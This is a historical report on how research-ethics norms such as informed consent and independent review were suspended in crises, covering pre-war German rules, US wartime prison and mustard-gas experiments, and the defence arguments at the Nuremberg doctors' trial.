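# Emergency suspensions of research ethics: what was suspended, why, and whether the norms came back

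## What an emergency suspension is and how recovery can be judged

An emergency suspension is a decision to set aside a rule that protects people because following it during a crisis would do too much harm. Governments and researchers have made such decisions in wars, epidemics and security crises, sometimes by open decree and sometimes in secret. They usually defend them with a necessity argument, the claim that a threat is grave enough to justify an act that would be wrong in ordinary times. Whether the rule comes back after the crisis matters because someone who accepts a two-year suspension to end an epidemic has not agreed to lose the protection for good. Yet when the decision is made, nobody can be sure how long the suspension will last.

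### The norms at stake

Four norms recur in this report. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after learning its purpose and risks. Its best-known wording comes from the judgment an American tribunal at Nuremberg delivered against Nazi doctors in August 1947. In the trial record held by the Harvard Law School Library, the judges' list of principles begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." Independent review means that people who neither run an activity nor gain from it approve or check it. Standards of evidence set how much proof of safety and benefit a treatment needs before doctors use it widely. A warrant is a judge's permission to search someone's home or listen to their calls, which investigators get by showing they have grounds.

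Warrants come from policing, but like the medical rules, they protect people from being subjected to a risk or an intrusion they did not choose for a public purpose. Examples are a patient whom doctors infect to study a disease and a citizen whose calls an agency records. Investigators cannot ask a suspect to agree to a wiretap without defeating its purpose, so the law requires a judge's approval in place of the consent a research subject would give. In a crisis, both protections face the objection that seeking permission takes time and the danger is too urgent for delay.

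### Research norms before 1939

A norm can be suspended only if it already exists, and historians disagree about how far research ethics norms existed before the Second World War. James H. Jones, who wrote the history of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched untreated syphilis run its course in Black men, held that in the 1930s no system of ethics compelled researchers to temper their curiosity with respect for patients' rights. An article in The Conversation quotes Jones but disputes the inference that researchers had no norms. It accepts that American civilian researchers had no written code, but argues that they had working rules and enforced them by rebuking violators in lectures and journals. Researchers were expected to test on animals first and to get the subject's consent for anything hazardous that offered the subject no treatment. Experimenting on oneself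 was considered admirable. When Giuseppe Sanarelli announced in 1897 that he had produced yellow fever in five people by injecting them without permission, William Osler, one of the most eminent physicians of the day, called such conduct criminal.

The older norm, unlike the modern one, depended on how dangerous the research was, and many researchers saw no need to ask for consent if harm was unlikely. The French physiologist Claude Bernard thought it acceptable to feed worm larvae to a woman condemned to death and look for worms in her body after her execution, because the larvae would not hurt her.

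Some early researchers did obtain written consent. In Havana in 1900, Major Walter Reed of the US Army exposed soldiers and Spanish volunteers to yellow fever to learn how it spread. He gave them a contract, in Spanish and English, setting out the risks and benefits. The historian Susan Lederer, in *The Cold War and Beyond*, treats this as a new step that not all other researchers followed. In 1906 Richard Strong inoculated 24 inmates of a Manila prison with an experimental cholera vaccine that turned out to contain live plague organisms. All of them fell ill and 13 died. A lengthy investigation cleared him, though members of the committee thought he had exceeded his authority. For a study of beriberi in 1912, he had each prisoner state in writing that he was taking part voluntarily. In 1933 the director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, Sanford Bates, refused to let Public Health Service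 researchers recruit inmates for encephalitis research because he believed that prisoners could not consent freely. The Public Health Service had begun the Tuskegee study a year earlier and was telling its subjects that they had "bad blood".

On this evidence, Jones goes too far. Osler's anger and Strong's change of habit are hard to explain unless researchers recognised a duty to ask for consent. But the duty was weakest towards people who were poor, confined or easy to mislead, and whether it protected them depended on who was in charge.

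Germany had written rules. In 1891, after a public outcry over experiments on prisoners with tuberculin, Robert Koch's supposed remedy for tuberculosis, the Prussian interior ministry barred prisons from using it against an inmate's will, according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*. A larger scandal followed an 1892 experiment in which the Breslau dermatologist Albert Neisser, looking for a syphilis vaccine, injected eight women and girls with serum from syphilis patients without telling them or asking their permission. Four later developed the disease, and Neisser insisted that they had caught it through prostitution. Moll and Krischel (2023), in *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931*, quote one of his assistants, who said that the team left alone anyone who expressly refused. The assistant also assumed Neisser knew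 perfectly well that telling the full truth would have ended the work.

On 29 December 1900 a disciplinary court reprimanded Neisser and fined him 300 marks. In a directive dated the same day, the Prussian minister for medical affairs told the heads of hospitals and clinics that doctors could no longer perform procedures with no diagnostic, healing or immunising purpose on minors or others without full legal capacity. Other adults had to give unambiguous consent after an explanation of the possible harm, and doctors had to note all of this in the patient's record. The Berlin psychiatrist Albert Moll, who had collected some 600 non-therapeutic experiments from the medical literature, soon pointed out that the directive did not cover trials of immunisation. Reuland (2004) recounts this in *Menschenversuche in der Weimarer Republik*, a study of human experiments in Germany between 1918 and 1933.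 Neisser had been attempting immunisation, so a doctor who repeated his experiment could have claimed the exemption.

Saxony, Bavaria, Württemberg, Hamburg and other German states adopted the Prussian text with little change, but researchers took little notice of it. Moll and Krischel give two examples. Paul Ehrlich arranged trials of his syphilis drug arsphenamine on several hundred patients without first obtaining their consent, and in 1912 the tuberculosis researcher Friedrich Franz Friedmann arranged the vaccination of 53 orphans without asking their guardians. By the 1920s most doctors and lawyers had forgotten the directive. Ludwig Ebermayer, a prominent jurist on medical questions, paraphrased it in 1924 without having seen the original. Reuland attributes this largely to the lack of any penalty.

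The Reich interior ministry tried again to regulate human experimentation on 28 February 1931, when it issued new guidelines. Julius Moses, a Social Democratic member of parliament, had been campaigning in the press against experiments on hospital patients, and several of the guidelines reflect his complaints. Moll and Krischel also count the Lübeck disaster as part of the background. Seventy-seven people, most of them children, died there after a laboratory let live tuberculosis bacteria into a vaccine. The deaths may have given the guidelines more weight, but they cannot have prompted them, because the Reich Health Council approved the draft in March 1930, a month before the first child died.

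An English translation appears in *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation*. Doctors had to test a new treatment on animals where they could, inform the patient, obtain clear consent and keep a written record. They were not to exploit social hardship. Moll and Krischel observe that neither the Nuremberg Code of 1947 nor the first Declaration of Helsinki of 1964 matched this protection. The ministry set stricter conditions for research that served no therapeutic purpose for the individual. It always required consent for such research, and prohibited it on the dying and on anyone under 18 whom it would endanger in any way.

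The guidelines contained an emergency clause. A doctor could begin a new treatment without consent if it could not wait, if it was meant to save life or prevent serious damage to health, and if circumstances made it impossible to ask first. The doctor then had to record those circumstances in detail. (The German word means that consent is missing, not "refused" as in the English version, which makes the exception much narrower.) The clause covered only the patient's own emergency, and nothing in the text allowed a doctor to experiment on one person because of a danger to others.

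Nobody was responsible for enforcing the guidelines. Benno Chajes, a Social Democratic health politician, wanted a law requiring an impartial scientific panel to examine hazardous experiments beforehand. The Munich physician Friedrich Müller had already told the Reich Health Council that outside supervision would cripple the enthusiasm of hospital doctors and make German research fall behind that of other countries. His view prevailed. Independent review of research therefore barely existed before the war, and the World Medical Association did not add a duty to consult ethics committees to the Declaration of Helsinki until 1975. Because there was so little review to suspend, the question of what the war did to research ethics is mainly about consent.

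Consent practices were also poor. Reuland examined 300 descriptions of experiments from the Weimar years and found that they mentioned consent only in isolated cases and almost never mentioned an explanation to the patient. An article that doesn't mention consent does not prove that nobody asked for it. Most of these experiments also took place before 1931, so they reveal more about the habits the guidelines were meant to change than about the guidelines' effect. One hostile observer who tallied dubious experiments found only 21 for 1931. Doctors may have been behaving better by then or writing more carefully, or he may have been losing interest.

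A rule can remain in force, undisputed, without protecting anyone. The guidelines formally stayed in force until 1945, and a handbook of etiquette for doctors reprinted them in every edition up to 1946. But no evidence has surfaced that anyone invoked them over an experiment after 1933, even as doctors in the concentration camps experimented on prisoners without their consent.

### Five questions and three outcomes

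Checking the statute book is therefore a poor way to find out whether a norm has recovered. Asking the same five questions about every case gives a fuller picture.

1. Did the text of the rule return? This is the easiest to check, and the German guidelines fail even here, since they were absent from the Reich legislation that remained valid after the war.
2. Did practice change? Strong's written statements from prisoners in 1912 are evidence of a change. The Prussian directive by itself is not.
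3. Did anyone enforce the rule? A norm that relies on the goodwill of the people it restrains may survive quiet years and then give way under the first serious pressure.
4. Did anyone answer for the breach? Neisser paid 300 marks and became a full professor in 1907, which told his colleagues roughly what the offence cost.
5. Did the victims learn what had happened to them, and did they receive compensation? People who never find out can neither complain nor sue, and the researchers or officials responsible have less reason to behave differently next time.

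The outcome depends on both the written rule and what people do in practice. A norm is restored when the old rule applies again in both. An exception is codified when lawmakers or regulators turn the suspension into a standing legal route with its own conditions. A practice is normalised when people routinely continue it after the crisis, whether or not the law changed.

A norm can survive a codified exception. The emergency clause of 1931 set out when a doctor could act without consent and what he had to write down afterwards, and a patient unconscious after an accident would have been worse off without it. But if officials can loosen the conditions at will, or if nobody checks that they are met, the exception may in time displace the rule, and a case that looks codified on paper will in fact have been normalised.

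The questions about enforcement, accountability and redress have more to do with whether a recovery will last and what the injured received. Their answers can conflict. Neisser's punishment did not change what other doctors did, while Strong changed his own practice even though investigators cleared him. After a single crisis, one norm can also be restored while the suspension of another becomes normal. Whether a norm seems to have recovered depends on when one looks, which complicates any test of the ratchet effect, the claim that powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards but never return to their earlier level.

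Some norms are stronger after a scandal than they were before it. This report counts them as restored, but where the earlier norm was weak, as consent was in German hospitals, the word makes it sound stronger than it was.

### The cases nobody found

Any tally of outcomes will draw mostly on exposed cases, and exposure has often come late or by luck. The Tuskegee study began in 1932, and government doctors published some 13 articles about its subjects, but the general public heard of it only in 1972. Lederer, who sat on the presidential committee that investigated American radiation experiments, gives an estimate of 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most Americans had no real idea of the scale of this research before 1994. Newspapers had covered some of it, but the public had no sense that the subjects had not understood what researchers were doing to them.

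The German record is even thinner. Reuland found almost nothing in the subjects' own words and knows of no lawsuit by any of them in the Weimar period. Much of what survives comes from the doctors' own articles, which opponents of orthodox medicine searched for evidence to use against it. Those opponents would have missed any experiment that nobody published. Surveillance is even harder to trace, because it generally works only while its targets don't notice it.

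This skews the count in two ways. Public anger tends to bring reform, so the cases that came to light probably include more recoveries than those that stayed hidden. But the worst conduct is also the most likely to cause a scandal. Journalists and historians have little reason to write about a modest suspension that ended on time, with the old rule back in use and nobody hurt, and there may have been many of these. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so the share of known cases that ended in restoration doesn't tell us how likely restoration is next time. The cases are better evidence of how norms came back or failed to, and of who influenced the outcome. Tuskegee took 40 years to become a scandal and the earliest radiation experiments took 50, so a clean record five years after a crisis is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

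## Allied medical research during the Second World War

Sanford Bates turned researchers away from the federal prisons when he was director of the Bureau of Prisons. Ten years later, under a different director, the Bureau let government doctors try to infect inmates in Indiana with gonorrhoea. By then the United States was at war, and a new federal agency was deciding which medical research the war required.

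### How the Committee on Medical Research chose its studies

The Committee on Medical Research began work in 1941 as a branch of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised civilian science for the war. According to Gross and Sampat (2025) in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, the Army and Navy brought the committee their medical problems, and the committee invited universities, companies and hospitals to propose research on them. It sent the proposals to the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, where more than thirty panels of leading researchers and military officers gave each proposal a letter grade. The committee usually followed their advice. It favoured relevance and speed over fundamental science, and it cut off projects when its priorities changed. By 1945 it had signed about 570 contracts worth some $400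 million in 2024 dollars, roughly the cost of four hours of American military operations.

The military had a real need for medical research. In the First World War, disease killed slightly more American servicemen than injuries did. In the Second World War, about seven died of disease for every hundred who died of injuries, a change that Gross and Sampat credit largely to wartime research.

The panels provided expert but not independent review, because the officers on them wanted the results. The procedure assigned no one to represent the people researchers would infect or test drugs on, so whether their interests came up depended on which officials handled the proposal.

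### Gonorrhoea at Terre Haute

The fullest record of such a discussion concerns a study at the federal penitentiary in Terre Haute, Indiana. It appears in *Ethically Impossible* (2011), the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues' report on later American experiments in Guatemala. In October 1942 Charles Carpenter of the University of Rochester asked for support to infect people with gonorrhoea and test ways of preventing it. For some 30 years the armed forces had relied on a treatment that required a man to inject a silver compound into his penis after sex, and the evidence that it worked was poor. Joseph Earle Moore, who chaired the National Research Council's subcommittee on venereal diseases, expected the forces to lose seven million days of duty a year to gonorrhoea, which he compared to losing two full armoured divisions.

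Alfred Richards, chairman of the Committee on Medical Research, replied that human experiments were "not only desirable but necessary" for many problems of war medicine. He insisted on volunteers who had heard a full explanation of the risks and signed a statement confirming this and waiving any claim for damages. Leaders of the Army, Navy and Public Health Service medical corps endorsed the plan on condition that the subjects were volunteers.

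Moore's subcommittee wanted to use prisoners, mainly because the study required men who would have no sexual contact for about six months. Prisons could ensure this and provide medical supervision and hospital facilities. The subcommittee also supposed that prisoners wanted to help win the war, and that the many who had already had gonorrhoea would worry less about catching it again. It rejected soldiers because they could not be kept away from women and because the forces would not spare them from training or combat. It ruled out psychiatric patients on moral grounds, holding that researchers should not experiment on "persons incapable of providing voluntary consent".

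The officials who had to approve the study worried mostly about legal action and bad publicity. James Paullin, the president of the American Medical Association, thought the research valuable but voted against it. He predicted that the details would reach an unscrupulous lawyer and that the waivers would not protect the people responsible. Vannevar Bush, who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, had similar doubts and consulted the Justice Department. Assistant Solicitor General Oscar Cox and Attorney General Francis Biddle answered that the problem was political, not legal. In their view, the experiments might technically break the law in some places, but "any criminal prosecution should be easily defended". Cox did not think the threat of criticism should hold up the work in wartime.

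James Bennett, the director of the Bureau of Prisons, agreed to pay each volunteer $100. He would not allow researchers to promise pardons or shorter sentences, though he expected the parole board to consider participation. He also told Moore to keep the experiments secret to protect morale in the prisons. Bush approved the study in March 1943 and assigned it to the Public Health Service instead of Carpenter's team.

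Work began that September. John Mahoney directed it from a laboratory in New York, and John Cutler, a 28-year-old doctor, ran it at the prison. The consent form described the procedure as "applying the germ to the end of the penis" and used slang names for the disease alongside the medical ones. It warned that modern drugs would not cure everyone and that the older treatments could cause complications. In all, 241 men took part. Besides the $100, each received a certificate of merit and a letter of commendation to the parole board, which the researchers probably did not mention beforehand.

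Before they could test any preventive, the doctors needed a method of infection that worked nearly every time. They varied the strain, the dose and the way they grew the bacteria, and took some strains from sex workers whom the local police had arrested, but nothing worked consistently. In February 1944 Mahoney reported that further research was unlikely to succeed and asked whether to stop. Moore's subcommittee told him to continue because such an opportunity was "unlikely to arise again unless under the impetus of a future war". A conference at the prison in April agreed to try one more approach, which also failed. The study ended in July, ten months after it began, without having tested any preventives.

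The men at Terre Haute knew more about what they were agreeing to than most research subjects of the period. The form told them, in words they used themselves, what the doctors would do and what might go wrong. But it also protected the officials, because each prisoner signed away his claim to damages if the drugs failed to cure him. Paullin complained that this might not stand up in court, not that it was unfair to the prisoners. Consenting at the outset also gave the men no say in whether the study was still worth the risk. When the lead investigator lost faith in it, the decision to continue fell to the subcommittee that had drafted the proposal.

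The insistence on volunteers was based on Richards's letter and the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Cutler later infected people without their consent in Guatemala, where he and his colleagues had less reason to fear either.

### Malaria at Stateville

The same wartime research office was less strict in its malaria programme. According to *The rise and fall of long-latency Plasmodium vivax*, it tested new drugs on neurosyphilis patients infected with malaria and turned to prisoners only when it needed more subjects. Doctors deliberately infected such patients because they believed that the fever treated syphilis of the brain. That might justify the infection, but it did not make the patients suitable subjects for an untried drug. Neurosyphilis can destroy a person's judgement, so some patients probably could not have met the test that Moore's subcommittee applied to psychiatric patients.

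The best-known of the prison studies took place at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois, under Alf Alving of the University of Chicago. In *Making Willing Bodies*, Harcourt (2011), a law professor at the same university, dates the project from March 1944 but puts the first "bite day" at 8 March 1945. Ten mosquitoes carrying a severe strain of vivax malaria bit each volunteer, and doctors then tested whether new drugs could prevent or cure the disease and how toxic they were. According to Nathan Leopold, a notorious murderer who was both a technician and a subject in the project, men in the control group got no treatment until they had run a fever of at least 102°F for five days in a row, and nearly all of them reached 106°F.

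Ernest Beutler, one of the doctors, recalled explaining the plan to eight or ten men at a time and taking questions. In front of a guard, the men then signed a mimeographed form that released the university, the researchers and the state from all responsibility. Beutler maintained that nobody had any reason to coerce or mislead the prisoners, because more of them volunteered than the project could use. Leopold, too, said that the doctors had warned every volunteer that he might die. Officially, nobody did, but in his memoir Leopold linked one death to the drug tests. No one followed the men's health over the long term.

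The project paid its prisoner volunteers between $10 and $100. Some early volunteers objected that they did not want money, and Alving replied that payment was needed to make the contract legal. A shorter prison sentence was worth far more to them than the money. In 1945 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* reported that the men had volunteered without any promise of reward, but in February 1947 the governor of Illinois announced special consideration for the 445 prisoners who had taken part during the war. His successor granted parole or commutation to 317 of them, including 24 men convicted of homicide. The usual reduction was two years. The early volunteers may have had only a hope of clemency, but later ones could see that many of their predecessors had received it.

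Officials and newspapers preferred to talk about patriotism. When the National Research Council made the malaria programme public in March 1945, it said that the prisoners understood "just how completely this is everybody's war". Leopold called his fellow subjects good soldiers. Harcourt argues that this language made the experiments acceptable to the doctors, the public and the prisoners, whatever the men's actual motives. Prison conditions plainly shaped some of those motives. Norval Morris, another Chicago law professor, found nearly 40 men in solitary confinement at Stateville who had asked to be there for their own safety. Men that frightened could prefer a hospital ward, even if it meant catching malaria. The prisoners gave informed consent, but it is much harder to say how freely they gave it.

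The wartime justification was that malaria was disabling American troops in the Pacific. But Gross and Sampat report that the malaria programme's main success during the war was showing that an existing drug, atabrine, was safe and effective. Chloroquine, which proved better, came too late. The search for a safer drug against relapses continued in prisons after the war and produced primaquine in 1950, according to *Origins and implications of neglect of G6PD deficiency and primaquine toxicity*.

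The Army kept paying for the malaria experiments on prisoners at Stateville after the Committee on Medical Research closed. Later wars renewed the argument for them. During the Vietnam War, when troops were encountering drug-resistant malaria, doctors infected prisoners with the resistant strains. By that time the project had a permanent staff of 18 inmates. In 1966 the warden said that prisoners had been more eager to volunteer during the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam than in peacetime.

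The wartime study had admitted only white men, to reduce the chance that immunity would distort the results. Black prisoners entered the research in 1950, because Alving's team wanted to know why antimalarial drugs such as primaquine made some people dangerously ill. Hannah Allen and James Tabery traced this part of the history in a June 2025 paper in the medical journal JAMA. The University of Utah's *A new look at the Stateville prison malaria experiments* summarises their findings. Doctors gave the Black prisoners heavy doses of primaquine and recorded the effects. The drug destroyed red blood cells faster than the body could replace them in up to a tenth of these subjects, causing pain, nausea and in some cases kidney failure. The researchers went on to study at least 80 men sensitive to the drug, and in 1956 they traced the reaction to an inherited shortage of the enzyme G6PD. This discovery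 helped to found the practice of testing patients' genes before prescribing certain drugs.

The Black prisoners earned less than the white ones. According to a press report, *New paper sheds light on experience of Black prisoners*, the researchers' reason was that the Black prisoners were given the drug but not infected with malaria. This was a poor reason, because the drug was the danger to these men. The researchers also recruited the Black prisoners' relatives and published the prisoners' initials, ages, heights and weights, whereas earlier subjects had appeared only as case numbers.

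In 1973 a prisoner in the project told the *Chicago Tribune* that he had been "coerced into the project — for the money" because he did not want to keep taking money from his family. Medical research on prisoners stopped the following year, at Stateville and across the country, amid concern about consent and coercion. When Pennsylvania ended such research in its prisons, 96 of the 175 inmates of one county prison wrote to a newspaper to protest, saying that the experiments had not harmed them and had let them pay off their fines and court costs. Morris and Beutler both thought a ban went too far. But the letter also supports the case for a ban, since a man who takes part in an experiment to clear his court costs is under pressure from the same state that holds him.

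Commentators long regarded the Stateville malaria experiments as a model of ethical research, although defence lawyers for the Nazi doctors at Nuremberg had cited them as early as 1947. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments (2013)* notes that commentators later came to treat them as a textbook case of abuse. Neither view fits all three decades of the experiments. The first volunteers knew roughly what they faced, and thousands of troops were falling ill with malaria. The drug study of the 1950s is harder to defend, because the doctors kept giving primaquine to men they knew it would hurt, and the men had less pay and less privacy. Stateville is the clearest example of a wartime practice that became normal. The experiments continued for 29 years after the war and ended when the public stopped accepting them.

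### Mustard gas and lewisite

The armed forces also experimented on their own men. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) reports that more than 60,000 American servicemen took part in tests of mustard agents and lewisite, chemical weapons that blister the skin. Most had a drop of liquid or a cup of vapour applied to the arm to test ointments. At least 4,000 had much heavier exposure, in gas chambers or on contaminated ground. The Chemical Warfare Service and the Navy ran the chamber tests in consultation with the weapons side of the wartime research office, so the tests did not go through the Committee on Medical Research.

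The chamber tests were meant to find out how long treated clothing would keep gas off the skin. In what the researchers called "man-break" tests, men in gas masks and protective suits spent one to four hours in a chamber at 90°F, then kept the suits on for up to 24 more hours. The Navy's masks turned out to leak. According to the Institute of Medicine, doctors checked for reddened skin the next day and sent the men back into the chamber daily or every other day until they had moderate to severe burns. In one series, where most of the men wore ordinary uniforms, 13 out of 24 developed severe lesions on the scrotum and 8 on the penis, some of which took a month to heal.

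Many of the men had volunteered to "test summer clothing" in return for extra leave. Veterans told the Institute of Medicine that they learned about the gas only on arrival, and that officers threatened them with court martial if they fell ill and refused to go back in. They were recalling events from 50 years earlier, but a 1943 Navy report supports much of their account. It advised against telling the men too much at first, and said that after a few sessions they could hear "almost anything without affecting their morale". Doctors were to play down the symptoms of suspected malingerers and send them into the chamber. One man's record noted mild laryngitis after his third session, and its final entry, after two more sessions, was "severe laryngitis".

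The tests at Camp Sibert in Alabama had to stop because too few men would take part. The official explanation was that commanders discouraged their soldiers from volunteering because they did not want to have to replace them. The Chemical Warfare Service's historian, who was at the camp, suspected that the men refused because they had seen the scars on earlier participants. If he was right, soldiers who knew what the tests involved tended to refuse.

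All the chamber subjects who spoke to the Institute of Medicine remembered being warned that they would go to prison if they talked. Officers showed some of them pictures of the military prison at Fort Leavenworth. Almost all of them kept the secret for 40 years or more, even from doctors who asked them directly about mustard gas, and a few told their wives only on their deathbeds. Nobody followed up their health, although researchers had known since 1933 that mustard gas could cause lasting illness. Only one of the three main chamber sites, the Naval Research Laboratory, had kept proper records of its subjects, so when subjects from the other sites applied for disability benefits, many could not prove that they had been exposed.

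In June 1991, the Department of Veterans Affairs relaxed its documentation requirements and recognised seven diseases, none of them cancers, as effects of the gas. Two years later, the Institute of Medicine concluded that exposure could cause cancers of the skin, lung, larynx and upper throat, as well as chronic lung and eye disease and psychological disorders. It urged the government to find the subjects, offer them medical care and announce publicly that they were free to speak. Military offices had taken months to hand over documents, and the institute's committee was certain that it had not seen everything.

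### The comparison with conscripts

Officials took more care over consent with prisoners than with servicemen, probably because an injured prisoner might find a lawyer or a reporter, whereas the armed forces could order their own men to keep quiet. Yet the servicemen, who knew less about their tests, faced the greater danger. They risked cancer decades later, while the prisoners were infected with gonorrhoea or malaria, which were miserable but usually treatable.

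The three studies also differed in secrecy, and openness did not always help the subjects. Mahoney's team published the Terre Haute results in January 1946. Newspapers covered Stateville admiringly from 1945, which probably prolonged the study. Secrecy was most harmful in the gas tests, where it kept sick men from telling their own doctors what might be wrong with them.

Defenders of wartime research point out that the state was forcing millions of other men to face worse. Harcourt asks why a country that drafts soldiers without their consent should need the consent of prisoners, who were surely safer in a malaria ward than on an invasion beach. He is probably right that the prisoners were safer. But conscription is a public rule that a legislature debates and applies to a whole class of citizens, and the state takes on obligations to those who are hurt. The gas subjects were already serving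 under that rule. Researchers secretly added another risk, and the secrecy kept many subjects from getting compensation they could have claimed if the enemy had burned them.

Richards and the heads of the medical services did not accept the argument either. They insisted on volunteers in late 1942, when the outcome of the war was still in doubt and the draft was in full operation. Asking for consent caused them little difficulty. Stateville had more volunteers than places, and the delay at Terre Haute came from the search for legal and political protection.

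The argument is strongest for Camp Sibert, where too few men might have volunteered to test suits that troops could have needed within months if recruiters had been frank. The Institute of Medicine accepted that the investigators expected heavy gas casualties and believed that their work would save lives. But a shortage of volunteers cannot explain why nobody examined the men afterwards, or why they still faced the threat of prison after Germany and Japan had surrendered. A 1975 report by the Army inspector general found that the neglect of research subjects had continued through the 1950s and 1960s.

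## The Nuremberg doctors' trial and the immunity given to Unit 731

The lawyers who cited Stateville at Nuremberg were defending 23 Germans, 20 of them doctors. The United States had charged them with war crimes and crimes against humanity, mainly over experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Three American judges began hearing the case on 9 December 1946 and sat for 139 days, according to Marrus in *The Nuremberg Doctors' Trial in Historical Context*. Many of the defendants denied taking part in the experiments. Their lawyers also argued that the experiments were lawful because Germany had needed them.

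### What the experiments were for

The German air force wanted to know how its crews could survive at high altitude, in cold seas and without fresh water. At Dachau, researchers put prisoners in low-pressure chambers, immersed them in freezing water to test ways of reviving them, and made others drink seawater. Doctors at Buchenwald infected inmates with typhus to test vaccines for the army. At Ravensbrück, the SS surgeon Karl Gebhardt and his assistants wounded the legs of Polish women and infected the wounds to test whether sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, would control the infection. Bradley (2015), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, connects the sulfanilamide tests with the death of the Nazi leader Reinhard Heydrich from an infected wound.

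Many of the prisoners died, and most of the survivors had permanent injuries. The judgment, in the transcript at the Harvard Law School Library, found that no subject in the record had consented. It also found that senior officials had planned and approved the experiments as "an integral part of the total war effort", so they were not the private projects of a few doctors.

### The defence arguments

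Most of the defendants pleaded military necessity or national emergency, according to the official summary in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*. In his final plea for Hitler's doctor Karl Brandt, the defense lawyer Robert Servatius said that soldiers were at risk from epidemics and that Germany expected gas attacks while it was short of 45 million gas masks. Four prisoners had died in tests of a drug against phosgene gas, but by his account the tests showed that a few tablets would protect everyone. He asked why the state should not force unwilling convicts to make a sacrifice when the whole community was in danger. If it could not, he said, then "human rights require the downfall of human beings". He added that American leaders had reasoned the same way when they sacrificed hundreds of thousands of people at Hiroshima to save their own soldiers.

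In their closing statement, prosecutors quoted their medical expert, Andrew Ivy, who had testified that nothing justified killing five people to save hundreds. That states a principle without arguing for it, and a government that sends conscripts into battle has already accepted some deaths to prevent others. A better answer starts from what Servatius himself admitted, that Field Marshal Keitel had refused to let the armed forces carry out such experiments and that the defendants had not wanted to burden the troops with them. If the danger had been grave enough to justify compulsion, it would have justified compelling soldiers, who were already under orders to risk their lives. Officials instead used camp prisoners, who could not refuse and had nobody to protect them. The judges also found that researchers had conducted many of the experiments at random and for no adequate scientific reason,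 so even a desperate war cannot have required those.

Servatius also argued that political leaders, not doctors, decide what the community needs. The lawyer for Fritz Fischer, Gebhardt's 29-year-old assistant, applied this argument to a junior officer. German military law punished a subordinate only if he knew his orders had a criminal purpose. Fischer had recently come back from the front, seriously ill, and his orders came from a general who was also a famous surgeon. The lawyer added that refusing would have saved nobody, because Gebhardt could easily have found another assistant.

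The prosecution showed that these men had been free to refuse. Fischer testified that he had been unwilling to set an example of disobedience in wartime, and that he had not feared a death sentence. Gerhard Rose, an air force adviser on tropical medicine, objected to the typhus experiments at a meeting of military doctors in May 1943, and nobody punished him for it. That December he instigated another experiment, in which six men died.

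Orders may excuse someone who obeys in fear of his life, but neither Fischer nor Rose could claim that. The experiments also broke the German guidelines of 1931, which still applied on paper, although Servatius claimed that the doctors had followed German regulations. Fischer's lawyer may have been right that someone else would have done the work, but almost any accomplice in a large crime could offer the same defence.

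Gebhardt argued that the Polish women were already under sentence of death for resistance, and that those who survived the experiments would escape execution. Prosecutors replied that none of the women who testified had been tried. Some 700 Polish women had arrived at Ravensbrück in September 1941, and there was no evidence that the Germans executed a substantial number of them. By law, the governor of occupied Poland had to decide against a pardon before each execution, and nobody showed that he had done so. The Germans also executed at least six of the women who had survived the experiments. Gebhardt's argument therefore fails on the facts, and even if he had been right about them, nobody had asked the women whether they wanted such a bargain. Ivy was willing to accept condemned prisoners as subjects, but only if they volunteered.

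The comparison with Allied research was harder to dismiss. In January 1947 Servatius cross-examined Werner Leibbrand, a German psychiatrist and medical historian testifying for the prosecution. Leibbrand said that prisoners were in a forced situation, so their agreement to an experiment was not voluntary. Servatius then produced a June 1945 issue of *Life* with photographs of American prisoners in the malaria programme. Lederer recounts that Leibbrand condemned those experiments too. In his final plea, Servatius argued that only people who were desperate or did not understand the risk would consent in return for money, cigarettes or shorter sentences. He also cited 13 experiments on a total of 223 children and doubted that their mothers had agreed.

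Prosecutors replied that informed volunteering was "a clear dividing line" between criminal research and research that might not be criminal. In the passage that the Mazal Library reproduces, they said, almost correctly, that nobody in the camps had even pretended to use volunteers. Wilhelm Beiglböck, however, claimed that the Roma in his seawater tests had volunteered, although he had carried a pistol, tied one man to a bed and taped his mouth shut to keep him from drinking fresh water.

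This line separates Dachau from Stateville. Servatius was also wrong to insist that nobody would agree to be infected with a venereal disease, because volunteers at Terre Haute had done so. But some Allied research falls on the wrong side of the line. Lederer describes an influenza study, paid for by the Committee on Medical Research, in a state institution for mentally disabled children and another for young offenders. Doctors vaccinated the residents and some months later fitted them with aviation masks and exposed them to the virus for four minutes. The American mustard gas tests would have helped Servatius far more than Stateville did, but the government had kept them secret. The Allied research did not excuse the defendants, because a crime remains a crime even when others have committed a lesser version of it, but it showed that the Allies had not met the standard they applied at the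 trial.

### Andrew Ivy and the Green Committee

Leibbrand's answer was awkward for the prosecution because its own witness had condemned American research along with German. Ivy, a leading physiologist, had to defend the American research. The presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) describes his part in the trial in *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*. The American Medical Association had appointed him as its consultant to the prosecutors in May 1946, probably in part because it trusted him to protect the interests of American researchers. During the war he had worked on high altitude and on making seawater drinkable, sometimes with human subjects. His work also counts against the necessity defence, since the Allies had studied the same problems without using the methods used at Dachau.

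In September 1946 Ivy wrote a set of rules for human experiments. They required uncoerced consent, prior animal tests and qualified researchers, and they ruled out most experiments likely to kill or disable. He described them as well established by custom. The American Medical Association adopted a shorter version on 11 December, two days after the trial opened, and printed it in small type among the minutes of a meeting.

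When Ivy testified in June 1947, he told the judges that the same principles governed medicine throughout the civilised world. Under cross-examination he admitted that nobody in America had printed such rules before December 1946, and that the association had acted because of his work on the trial. Until then, he said, the rules were "understood only as a matter of common practice". This was true of the best American practice, such as Alfred Richards's insistence on informed volunteers in 1942, but Ivy presented it as the general practice. Lederer reports that the association's leaders considered a consent rule in 1916 and decided against it, partly because they thought it would hold back research.

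He also had to defend Stateville, which was in his home state of Illinois. Harkness (1996) shows in *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* that, after the criticism in court, Ivy encouraged the governor, Dwight Green, to appoint a committee to evaluate prison research and offered to chair it. Green accepted. Ivy then cited the committee, which had never met, as authority for his testimony that research on American prisoners was ethically ideal.

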